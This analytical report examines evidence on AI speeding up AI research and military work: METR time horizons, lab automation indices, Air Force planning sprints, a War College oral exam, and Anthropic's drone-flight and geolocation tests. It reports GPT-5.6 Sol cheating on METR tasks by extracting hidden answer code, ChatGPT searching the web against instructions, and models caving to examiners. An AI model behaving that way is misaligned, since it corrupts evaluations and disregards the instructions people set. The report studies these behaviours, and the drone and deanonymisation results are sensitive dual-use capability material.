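Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. If h is four hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. METR's own curve also has a term for how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, which METR estimates separately for each model.

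A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do any four hours of an employee's work, because METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a newly hired contractor, and software can score every task. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole product instead of running an automatic check.

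In METR's original paper, the leading models had time horizons of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR later corrected an error that affected its measurements. The evidence of growth is strong enough to take seriously, but the newest models are too capable for the test to measure well.

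In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what counts as a success.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
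| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work, so we can learn almost nothing from that row. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

Results on a few long tasks can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, and the simple formula gives a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the three cheating attempts raises these figures to 57% and 21 hours, and counting them as successes raises them to 70% and 37 hours. The real figures are further apart because METR also estimates how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.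 If a model appears to succeed on most of the longest tasks, the estimated rate hardly falls and reaches 50% only at lengths far beyond any task in the test.

METR's usual rule makes the most sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because reading a hidden solution doesn't help when none exists. But the rule may understate ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR stated that the review did not change its conclusions.

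Cheating aside, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January update take a person eight hours or longer, so a horizon estimate of 50 hours would be mostly extrapolation. The human completion times are also noisy. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

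A critic on LessWrong complained in *how to game the metr plot* that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025. Because the topics were public, a company could train on similar work, perhaps by accident. A commenter replied that six years of models and similar trends in other data support the upward trend. Both points seem right. The trend is much better supported than any one model's place on it, and METR can't currently use its data to distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon.

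### What the companies record about themselves

Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show whether AI is speeding up AI development, and that answering that question requires evidence from inside AI companies. It published some of this evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI collaborating under close human direction, and AL4, or "leads", as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the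 work, and no area had reached AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such a measurement and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks. For example, an AI judge might credit an agent with an idea that a researcher had explained in an unrecorded meeting.

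The 26% also doesn't measure how many people agents have replaced. If a team completes 100 tasks led by people and then adds 35 small ones led by agents, agents lead 26% of the total and the people are as busy as before. If agents instead take over 26 of the original 100 tasks, their share is the same, but people have about a quarter less to do. The index doesn't distinguish between these cases or show how much the extra tasks were worth.

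Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its research, which is compatible with the index. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula would give a total speed-up of only 1.35. To reach two, the work on which Claude merely collaborates would also have to go about 1.6 times as fast. These estimates are rough because shares of work are not shares of time. Human code review is another limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

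OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month. It announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's description. But a success rate that includes those tasks overstates what the agents could do alone, and any estimate of the benefit should account for the time people spent helping.

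Outsiders have had trouble checking these records. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's judgment about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This commercial reason is plausible, but it would also apply to the strongest evidence of acceleration.

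Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by people who could see all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Whether the gains build on themselves

The fastest forecasts assume a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model such loops with elasticities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the percentage of further improvement that results from an initial 1% improvement.

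In a simplified case with a product of 0.5, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, with the gains dying out at a total of about 20%. If the product were 1 or more, each round would be at least as large as the last, and progress would keep accelerating without any further push. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for this but seem to be getting stronger.

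They also distinguish narrow ability, such as AI getting better at optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ability at economically valuable tasks. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is an example of what narrow progress could look like. In one part, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found training data that brought the model's score for good behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is notable for a weaker model improving a stronger one, but the score covered only the ten behaviours the agent was trying to improve.

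Observers who looked for an overall acceleration in 2026 have mostly found less than one might expect from the companies' automation figures. In May, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. Anthropic's index rose steeply over the same months. These findings can all be true if agents are taking over tasks that were not holding the research back.

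A loop that is too weak today could still strengthen if agents learned to choose experiments well. People would then need to direct and check less of the work, and the remaining bottleneck might be computing power. The shadow evaluations suggest that the models of mid-2026 had not reached that point.

### From AI research to physical experiments

AI research is an unusually favourable field for agents. A training run in the experiment by Chen and colleagues took half an hour, so five agents could try about 150 methods within two days. A naval laboratory that ran one sea trial a week would need almost three years to run 150 trials. It could run several at once, but only with more ships, crews and instruments. Agents that learn by trying many things and keeping the best would lose much of their advantage in such work.

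Simulation can restore some of that speed if the simulator is accurate. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised a single benchmark did not produce methods that worked elsewhere, but agents that optimised three to five varied benchmarks did. Similarly, a sonar program tuned on recordings from one sea might fail in colder or noisier water. A laboratory would need ships to collect recordings from many places and seasons before its agents could start.

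Poor judgment also does more harm when experiments are slow. The detector agent could have retested its rejected ideas on better data in a few hours. In a field where each test takes a month and uses up an expensive prototype, an agent that draws strong conclusions from weak trials might waste a year before anyone noticed. An experienced engineer could catch such mistakes, but then the engineer's time would limit how many projects the agents could run.

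Skill at software also transfers unevenly to other tasks. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Newer models may do much better, and an agent can ask a technician to do the physical work. Technicians at a weapons laboratory would follow its instructions far better than the novices in the biology trial did, but they would still have to wait for metal to cool and for a test range to become free.

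The results therefore apply best to the parts of military research done on a computer, such as signal processing, control software and data analysis. Cyber attack is the military work most similar to AI research, and METR includes cybersecurity tasks when it measures time horizons. For a new sensor or missile, the evidence supports the claim that agents can speed up software and design work, but no controlled experiment has yet shown them shortening the whole process from idea to working device.

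## Military planning and strategy tests against officers

Planning an operation requires no factory or test range, so armed forces can compare AI with their own officers fairly cheaply. The US Air Force and the US Army War College have done so, and academics have tested language models in simulated crises. In the Air Force's tests, software wrote plans much faster than people did, and in one test the best tool also made fewer errors. But the Air Force has not reported how any of these plans would have fared against an opponent.

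### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each two-week sprint covers one small part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force write software for the task and test it with crews in a simulated battle.

In DASH-1, in April 2025, US and Canadian crews decided which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as a target to strike or a unit to resupply. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software. Crews decided seven times faster with the software, according to an official Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).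 The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors about as often. The crews used the software second, so some of the speed gain may have come from practice.

DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. It produced the most quoted figure of the series, which comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, which are plans that say which forces do what, when and against which objective. The software wrote ten in about eight seconds, about 400 times the staff's rate.

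The software was 120 times faster if we count only the wait for a set of plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave a lower figure, 16 times, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He may have been counting a different part of the job, but DefenseScoop doesn't explain how the Air Force calculated his figure.

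Accounts of the plans' quality differ too. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. General Claude, however, said that some of the plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer in a hurry could easily miss such a mistake, because the rest of the plan looks sensible.

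The speed advantage shrinks once somebody has to check the plans. An officer who wants three valid plans from a tool that is right 70% of the time will have to check a little over four on average. At two minutes per plan, that takes nearly nine minutes, compared with the staff's 16. On those assumptions, the software is about twice as fast as the staff. The true gain may be larger, since the staff's plans also contain errors and take time to check.

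Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options during a battle, so the value of the extra options depends almost entirely on how well the software ranks them.

### The sprint in which software made fewer errors

In DASH-3 in September 2025, the tools had to write whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. The crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's figures. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

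Henley doesn't give the number of officers or plans. If the percentages are simple counts, a score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans, and one that rounds to 48% requires at least 21. Even with samples that small, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap if the plans were independent. They probably weren't, because one crew's plans tend to share the same mistakes, and a few weak crews could have lowered the human score a lot. The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general, with no scores for the other tools or the best crew.

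Ohlund also cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

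People and software received the same roughly 20 pages of background, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot some of this under pressure, while the best tools did not. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The result is a reasonable guide to how a crew might compare with software in an unfamiliar battle when the data are tidy, but in a war some of the data would be late or false.

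Officers may do better on subjects they know. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four Brazilian Air Force analysts and a small language model took a ten-question test on air doctrine. Three analysts got full marks and the fourth got eight. The model also got eight, in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took between 15 and 42. The test was too small to establish much, and a leading model might have got everything right.

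DASH-3 may also have missed the kind of error General Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added some effects, such as a closed airfield, by hand. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

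In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. One company's software proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's wrote the full plans. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, and the article gives no figure for how many of the plans were valid.

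| Experiment | Task | Developer teams | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | 5 | Decisions 7 times faster | Errors on par with people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | 16 times faster, or 400 times as many plans | On par with people; 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write whole courses of action | 7 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
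| MASH, May 2026 | All three together | 7 | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figure |

Each tool's error rate matters more when tools are used in sequence. According to Breaking Defense, writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, the finished plan would be sound only about 67% of the time. A later step might correct an earlier mistake or build on it.

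The Air Force doesn't say in its accounts which tools used language models. A program can search through combinations of aircraft, weapons and fuel without one. The sprints are therefore good evidence that software can help with battle management, but weaker evidence about AI agents.

### The War College's oral examination

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, tested leading language models in a pilot called MilBench. ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 took the oral examination that students take after their core courses (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*).

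Eight faculty members in three panels questioned the models by voice in February and March 2026. Each panel asked two or three questions from the college's official list of 12, then improvised follow-ups. One question asked for a strategy to keep hostile powers from establishing a presence in the Western Hemisphere. In grading, the examiners gave equal weight to integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The models received no course materials.

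On the college's 4.33-point scale, Claude averaged 3.98, an A. ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38 and Gemini averaged 3.28, all B-pluses. Boyce and colleagues report that all four models passed, but they seem to have applied a more lenient rule than the one for students, who need at least a B in every category. ChatGPT's lowest category grade was a B-minus, so it passes only if its category grades are combined.

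Claude's lead was statistically significant by the study's own test. However, the test's sample of 13 to 16 per model counted each category grade separately. An examiner who liked Claude's manner could have raised all three of its grades, so the evidence is weaker than the test result suggests.

The examiners also knew they were grading AI, and no students faced the same panels for comparison. Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or better compared with graduating students as they remembered them. One gave grades in the A range, then predicted below-average or failing grades in a later survey. Nagl co-wrote the study and sat on a panel, and Claude named him among the key thinkers behind American counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the risk of bias, and suggest having examiners grade anonymous transcripts next time.

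The follow-up questions revealed more than the grades did. All four models tended to back down when an examiner challenged them. Claude answered one challenge about a planning error with "Of course. You're right." Students sometimes do this too, but a staff officer is most useful when correcting a general's mistake. ChatGPT searched the internet despite an instruction not to, and cited a course curriculum it had never seen. The models' answers also got worse as the sessions went on, and Gemini's declined the most.

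Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models understand strategic concepts well enough to pass, but that the examination does not measure the ability to make independent decisions with serious consequences. They also mention a War College exercise in which an AI system did not alert planners to Taiwan, a critical variable, because the scenario's data omitted it. An experienced officer would be expected to notice the omission.

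### Thunderforge's 36%

Neither DASH nor MilBench measured uplift with randomly assigned teams. A test of Thunderforge, a planning programme that Scale AI works on for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, may have done so. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material from Breaking Defense, reports that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups.

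The summary credits this to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". It also leaves out the number of teams, how the testers assigned them, and who judged their work. Much of the summary describes a new Scale AI eBook for senior commanders. The 36% remains a vendor's claim until somebody publishes the test.

The figure is at least plausible, and it measures how quickly people finish a job with the software's help, which is more useful than how quickly the software writes plans. But mission analysis is only an early stage of planning, in which staff work out what their orders require, what forces they have and what limits apply. If it took a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36% would shorten the whole process by 9%.

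Thunderforge's more ambitious features may not have been part of the test. In January 2026, Tadross and Jonker wrote that its agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to look for weaknesses in a plan. If that works, it could make plans better as well as faster to write.

### Judgment in simulated crises

Judgment is harder to score than speed or validity, because a crisis may have no correct answer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured how closely language models' choices resembled those of experts. The 214 human players had military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and played in 48 teams as advisers to a US president. In the game, an American carrier group confronts a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then respond after it misfires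 and causes Chinese casualties.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefings and simulated whole teams, including their discussions. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were less like the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the new weapon choose targets automatically, although all three models were also more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon.

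The simulated teams argued much less than real ones, and Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the players' choices. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to rehearse against a particular foreign leader.

The designers built the game to have no best action, so a choice that differs from the experts' isn't necessarily worse. But the differences mean a commander shouldn't assume a model's advice will resemble an experienced staff's. All three models are long out of date, so the size of the differences is mostly of historical interest.

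*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one and told only that side that this was an accident.

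Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline. Each figure comes from eight games or fewer, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The results still suggest that a model's success in one kind of crisis is a poor predictor of its success in another. The scenarios also differed in what was at stake, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

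No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No people played, so the games can't show whether officers would have backed down more often or got better results. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

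These games are a reason for caution about the Air Force's emphasis on speed. Saving 18 minutes could be decisive when a missile is heading for an airfield, but in a nuclear crisis someone might need that time to realise that the other side's last move was an accident.

### Plans that meet an opponent

A panel can check whether a plan is feasible, for example whether the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons suit the targets. But an opponent can still defeat a plan that passes these checks, especially a predictable one.

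Suppose a supply convoy can take a northern or a southern road, and an opponent has enough troops to ambush only one road. The table gives hypothetical probabilities that the convoy gets through.

| | Opponent guards the north | Opponent guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 30% | 90% |
| Convoy goes south | 70% | 30% |

A panel grading single plans would prefer the northern road, which is better when unguarded (90% of convoys get through, against 70% on the southern road) and no worse when guarded. But if the software always picks the north, the opponent will learn to guard it, and only 30% of convoys will get through. If the planners choose at random, going north 40% of the time and south 60%, 54% get through whichever road the opponent guards. The panel would mark down the plans that go south, which are most of them, even though choosing at random gets nearly twice as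 many convoys through as always going north does once the opponent adapts.

Software may be easier to predict than a military staff, because an opponent might be able to buy the same model and ask it the same question. MilBench offers weak evidence of this. Claude gave nearly identical opening answers when two panels asked it the same question, and all four models picked the Indo-Pacific when they could choose a region to discuss.

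The DASH scenarios included simulated enemy forces, but the published results cover only the speed, number and validity of the recommendations, so they don't show which side would have won. The Air Force seems aware of this gap. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a later sprint focused on game theory and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but it gives no scores.

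Simulation during an operation could help. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, writes that the Army's current command systems lack built-in simulation for exploring courses of action as events unfold, and describes a tool intended to provide it. However, a real opponent will look for anything the programmers of a simulated opponent left out. Air-combat trials have set software against human pilots, but flying one aircraft well is a different skill from planning an operation. A more direct test of planning would be a two-sided war game in which some teams have the AI tools, their opponents can adapt, and the organisers record who wins.

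### Planning with weapons that already exist

Even a tool that beat every human planner would be choosing from a list of equipment people had already built. In DASH-3, the list included each weapon's chance of success. The software searched for good combinations and could not propose a jammer that wasn't on the list. The result is evidence for the first of the five steps, beating experts at set tasks.

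New combinations of existing equipment can matter a great deal in war, and software may find ones that officers overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane when he needs to investigate something. The exercise made him consider satellites, which might do the job without putting the plane at risk. This benefit fits Scale AI's claim that faster planning would make existing forces more effective. But satellites are existing equipment, and an agent that invented a better sensor would have to work out how well it performed before anyone had recorded data on it.

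## Simulated weapons engineering and intelligence work

In the planning tests, software chose among existing weapons. The tests Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 come closer to weapons development. In three of them, a model writes the software that flies a small drone. Three others test whether a model can identify or locate people.

Anthropic tested four of its models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. It compared them with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

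### Flight software in a simulator

Each model got a written brief and a simulated quadcopter with wind and noisy sensors. It wrote a program, flew the drone, studied the results and camera footage, and revised the program before the next flight. It had 12 flights per trial, or 15 in the payload test. Conditions varied slightly between flights so that no model could memorise a single case, but every model faced the same variations.

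In the first test, the drone had to hit a vehicle on a road. It started in the air a few hundred metres away, with the vehicle marked in the first camera frame. Anthropic created nine settings by changing how the vehicle moved, what it looked like and what surrounded it. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each setting, or 540 launches in all.

Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20% of its launches. Its success rate was 80% when the vehicle was parked and easy to see, 47% when it was moving at road speed, and 8% when it was a drab colour. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

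Opus 5's 20% success rate depends heavily on which settings Anthropic included. The easiest setting accounted for about 48 of its roughly 108 hits, and without it the rate would have been about 12.5%. The score also counts every launch, including those a model used to find its mistakes. A model that missed four times and then hit eight times in a row would score 67%, even though its finished program had never missed. And because launches in the same trial share much of their code, 60 launches provide less evidence than 60 independent attempts. The gap between Opus 5 and K3, which hit on 1.6% of launches, is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Mythos Preview (13%) and Mythos 5 (10%) may be due to chance.

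In the second test, the drone had to find a target and drop three weights as close to it as possible. In the table, a flight counts as successful if the median miss was within five metres.

| Test and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike: parked, easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Strike: moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
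| Strike: all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload: fixed, marked target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Payload: slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |
| Payload: camouflaged, zigzagging car | 44% | 53% | 30% | almost none | almost none |
| Payload: weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

In the third test, the drone had to fly a route in wind while its GPS signal failed or gave false positions. Anthropic scored each program on five new flights after 12 practice flights, so this test measures the finished program more cleanly than the strike test does.

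With a good signal, every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away, and about a third of its flights came within five metres. The two Mythos models typically ended just under 30 metres away, and K3 and Sonnet 5 ended well over 100 metres away. All the models did poorly when the signal drifted slowly away from the true position, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

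### What the flight scores leave out

Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound, because a human partner with internet access could correct many of the mistakes that limited the weaker models. The simulator also made some things artificially hard, because many real drones have better cameras and vehicles are easier to camouflage in simple graphics than in real life.

But simple graphics also make the task easier, because the program never has to cope with the glare, dust and shadows of a real road. A real drone may also have a slightly bent propeller or a loose camera mount. The simulator returned complete footage and logs after every launch. A real one-way drone, however, destroys itself when it hits, so 12 test flights might use up 12 drones.

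The floor is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well these models could write this kind of software for this simulator with some help. It is a much weaker guide to how often a real drone would hit its target. Software that succeeds 80% of the time against a parked car in a simulated empty field could succeed far less often outdoors.

GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* warns that a technically feasible system may not be useful in combat. The most sophisticated models may need to run on computers outside the drone, and an enemy can jam the connection. Anthropic's design avoids this problem because the model writes the drone's program before the flight. However, the program then can't use the model when the drone encounters something new.

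No human engineers attempted the tasks, which is the most serious omission for any claim about experts. Opus 5's 20% would be superhuman if good engineers with the same 12 flights managed 5%, but unimpressive if they managed 60%. Anthropic says models can now do some military and intelligence tasks that only scarce, highly trained experts could do before. The tests don't show this for flight software, because they didn't compare the models with those experts.

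Drone-Bench, a related benchmark that Anthropic helped Andon Labs design, uses a real drone, which must find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon divided this job into five sub-tasks. To set a human baseline, its staff wrote a program for each sub-task with the help of coding agents. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so the baseline represents a competent team rather than the best one.

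Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models Andon tested. In ten simulated runs, it matched or beat the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but its average reached the baseline on only three. When Andon put the model's software on the real drone, the software detected and followed the person better than the baseline did. But it had mapped the office badly and flew the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway. It couldn't fly the drone from one room to another without help.

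A drone that can't reach the right room can't follow a person there, so passing four of the five sub-tasks does not amount to 80% of a working system. Anthropic is more optimistic about the technology and concludes that models will suddenly be able to do the whole job once they learn to map. That seems plausible, but the best model had reached only about 47% of the baseline on mapping. The drone also flew slowly and in a single office, so even complete success would not have shown how it would perform outdoors.

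### Finding people from photographs and posts

The intelligence tests have clearer practical results because several of them use real data. The photo test used 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Mythos Preview's median error in locating them was 37 km, compared with 151 km for champion GeoGuessr players. Anthropic concluded from this comparison that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at the task.

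The players' scores are only a proxy because they never saw these photos. Their scores come from 458 duels using Google Street View, where every scene is on a street. The Flickr scenes were much more varied, although Anthropic had removed those that were impossible to place, such as close-ups. Being able to move around helped the players, but some Flickr photos may show landmarks that are easier to recognise than an ordinary street. It isn't clear whether these differences favour the players or the models overall. A fourfold gap is still good evidence that the best models are at least near champion level. Showing champion players a few hundred of the same photos would be a cheap way to settle how they compare.

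A median error of 37 km is often small enough to identify a region but not a building. Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of the photos within 1 km, Opus 5 placed 18.0% and Sonnet 5 placed 9.9%. Anthropic also tested the models on photos from after their training data ended and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers.

In another test, models estimated where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts in 2010, using a restricted search tool. The median error was 20.1 km for Mythos Preview and 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. To check for memorisation, Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than always guessing New York.

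At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of the users (8%) within 1 km of home. Anthropic attributes 23 of these successes mostly to luck, which leaves 112, or about 7%. Most of those users had mentioned a specific place, such as a street or a campus building, so the test mainly shows that models can find what people have already revealed with little effort. Anthropic expects the models could do better for real investigators, who would have more than a week of posts and fewer restrictions on searching.

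The third intelligence test used only synthetic data. A model generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The models under test had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into categories of interest to an investigator. The test had 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty.

Anthropic scored the answers with a measure called F1:

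F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the true links that it finds. If 16 links exist and a model proposes ten, of which eight are correct, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 62%. A perfect score was probably impossible because the posts didn't always contain enough evidence. Mythos Preview came closest to the maximum at every level.

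Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a median-length sample of 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. No analyst did the task, so the comparison covers only speed, not accuracy. The posts also contained artificial, repetitive phrasing, and a language model may find text written by another language model unusually easy to interpret. Anthropic treats the scores as a guide to differences between models, not as a prediction of how well they would do in a real investigation.

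False alarms would be a bigger problem in a whole city than in a small fictional world. Suppose 100 people out of 100,000 are of real interest, and a model flags 90% of them but also 2% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people correctly and 1,998 wrongly, so about 96% of its suspects would be innocent. An agency would have to check each suspect, losing much of the time the model had saved, or it would harm many innocent people.

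### The gap between open-weight and frontier models

Kimi K3 was far behind the best models on the strike and navigation tests, where it did about as badly as Sonnet 5, but it was much closer to them on intelligence work. It roughly matched them at linking accounts in the easy and medium samples and fell behind only in the hard ones. Its median error on the Twitter test was 26.4 km, between those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, had a median error of 31.0 km, almost the same as Sonnet 5's.

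The ranking in the photo test can depend heavily on the measure. K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost identical median errors, 385 km and 384 km, but K3 would be more useful for finding an exact place because it put 16.7% of the photos within 1 km of the correct location, about 1.7 times Sonnet 5's share.

One possible reason for the pattern is that the intelligence tasks mostly reward knowledge and careful reading, whereas flight software requires a model to learn from a series of failed flights. A company's refusals and account bans offer the least protection where open-weight models are nearly as good as its own, which currently seems to be the case more for intelligence work than for weapons software.

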